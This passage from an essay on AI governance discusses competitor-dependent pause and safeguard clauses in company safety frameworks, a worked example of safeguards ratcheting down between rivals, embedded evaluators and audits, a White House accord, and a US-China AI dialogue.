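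Better information can change the answer. If monitoring showed that the chance of a three-month lead was only 10 percent, stopping would be worth it as long as being overtaken was less than half as bad as a disaster. Someone who thought being overtaken was a fifth as bad as a disaster would refuse to stop before learning this but agree afterwards. Someone who thought the two were equally bad would still refuse.

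### Company rules that depend on competitors

Some AI companies' safety policies take competitors' behaviour into account. The companies revise these policies often, so the date of each version matters.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This applies the idea of using a lead to slow down to a single company.

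The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that strict safeguards prevent less harm once a similar model is already available. But OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so later wording may differ.

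The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It says that whether DeepMind adopts the measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Under all three policies, the company itself judges its competitors. It can test their released models, but it usually has to guess how capable their unreleased models are and how well those models are guarded. It also gains commercially from concluding that it has no lead or that a competitor has been careless.

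The word "significant" gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the company would almost never have to pause for safety, since Amodei says American companies are rarely further apart than that. If a few months is enough, the clause could apply quite often. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a "several-month model lead". Anthropic can evidently recognise a lead and give up some of it, but outsiders can't tell when the policy would require it to.

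If two companies each promise to pause only if they have a significant lead, and they are level, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. An earlier Anthropic pledge had a similar weakness. It applied only if every rival slowed down too, so a single refusal was enough to release Anthropic from it.

Rules about safeguards can loosen in turn. Suppose two companies each rate their own safeguards at 90 out of 100, and each promises only to stay 5 points above the other. As long as both know the true scores, neither can go lower. But suppose each thinks the other's safeguards are 10 points weaker than they are:

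1. The first company sees the second at 80 and lowers its own safeguards to 85.
2. The second sees the first at 75 and goes down to 80.
3. The first now sees the second at 70 and goes down to 75.

Each company believes throughout that it is the more careful one, and nothing in the promise stops the decline. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts should prevent this if the company applies it strictly. But even with accurate information, a third developer with safeguards of only 40 could lead both of the others to lower theirs to 45. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

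### What outside evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the facts needed to apply these rules. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and examine how it trains its models as well as testing the finished ones. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same.

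An early result shows that outsiders can measure how fast a company is improving its AI models. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. A competitor or a government would need this kind of information to trust a joint slowdown.

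According to thezvi, the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for its six-week delay, since nobody else knew the original start date. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock-market listing. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the company probably did move a date. But only someone inside the company could check the new date, or whether anyone uses a new model for forbidden research during the 14-day wait.

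The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks that evaluators will achieve little without a government behind them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors have influence because the state can punish banks. He also notes that Amodei's worry led him to ask for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

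Karpf is right about enforcement, and Amodei's November essay partly answers him. Amodei now wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and lets the government block dangerous models, even inside a company. Evaluators without legal powers can't make a company stop, but they can still be useful. A joint slowdown depends on each company knowing what the others are doing, and evaluators can warn competitors if a company hasn't stopped.

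From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to pay for independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the auditors will check whether companies comply with the law, which doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

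Gan's model suggests that this omission matters more than the audits. In the main example, making three racing companies each spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common limit on research lowers it to 4.1 percent. The figures are illustrative, but the reason for the difference applies more generally. An audit can make a company more careful, but it doesn't reduce what the company gains by finishing first.

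In the same model, the companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published every research finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that real companies keep some findings private and publish others late, and that foreign rivals could also read the published findings. A government that wants to preserve its lead over China would therefore have a reason not to slow its own companies this way.

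The accord could still help a joint slowdown later. If the companies agreed on a limit, the auditors who check their safety controls could also check how much computing power they use for research. But an agreement among the six companies would cover only one side of the rivalry with China.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November, but neither the exchange nor any outcome has been confirmed.

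A channel for incidents is useful even if neither side slows down. If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation could keep officials from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But a joint slowdown requires a way to tell whether either country has changed its pace, which the channel would not provide. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress in AI and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

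Chinese statements suggest more interest in managing accidents than in limiting speed. Xi's call in July for early-warning and emergency-response systems fits well with an incident channel. Chinese state newspapers treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to keep China behind, but Beijing might privately accept limits that its press rejects, especially if they also bound American companies.

Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help convince Beijing that American companies had slowed down, if the two companies let them publish their findings. But until Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also admit outside evaluators, Washington would have to judge their speed from released models, chips and data centres, and it could take months to see from these that China had broken an agreement.
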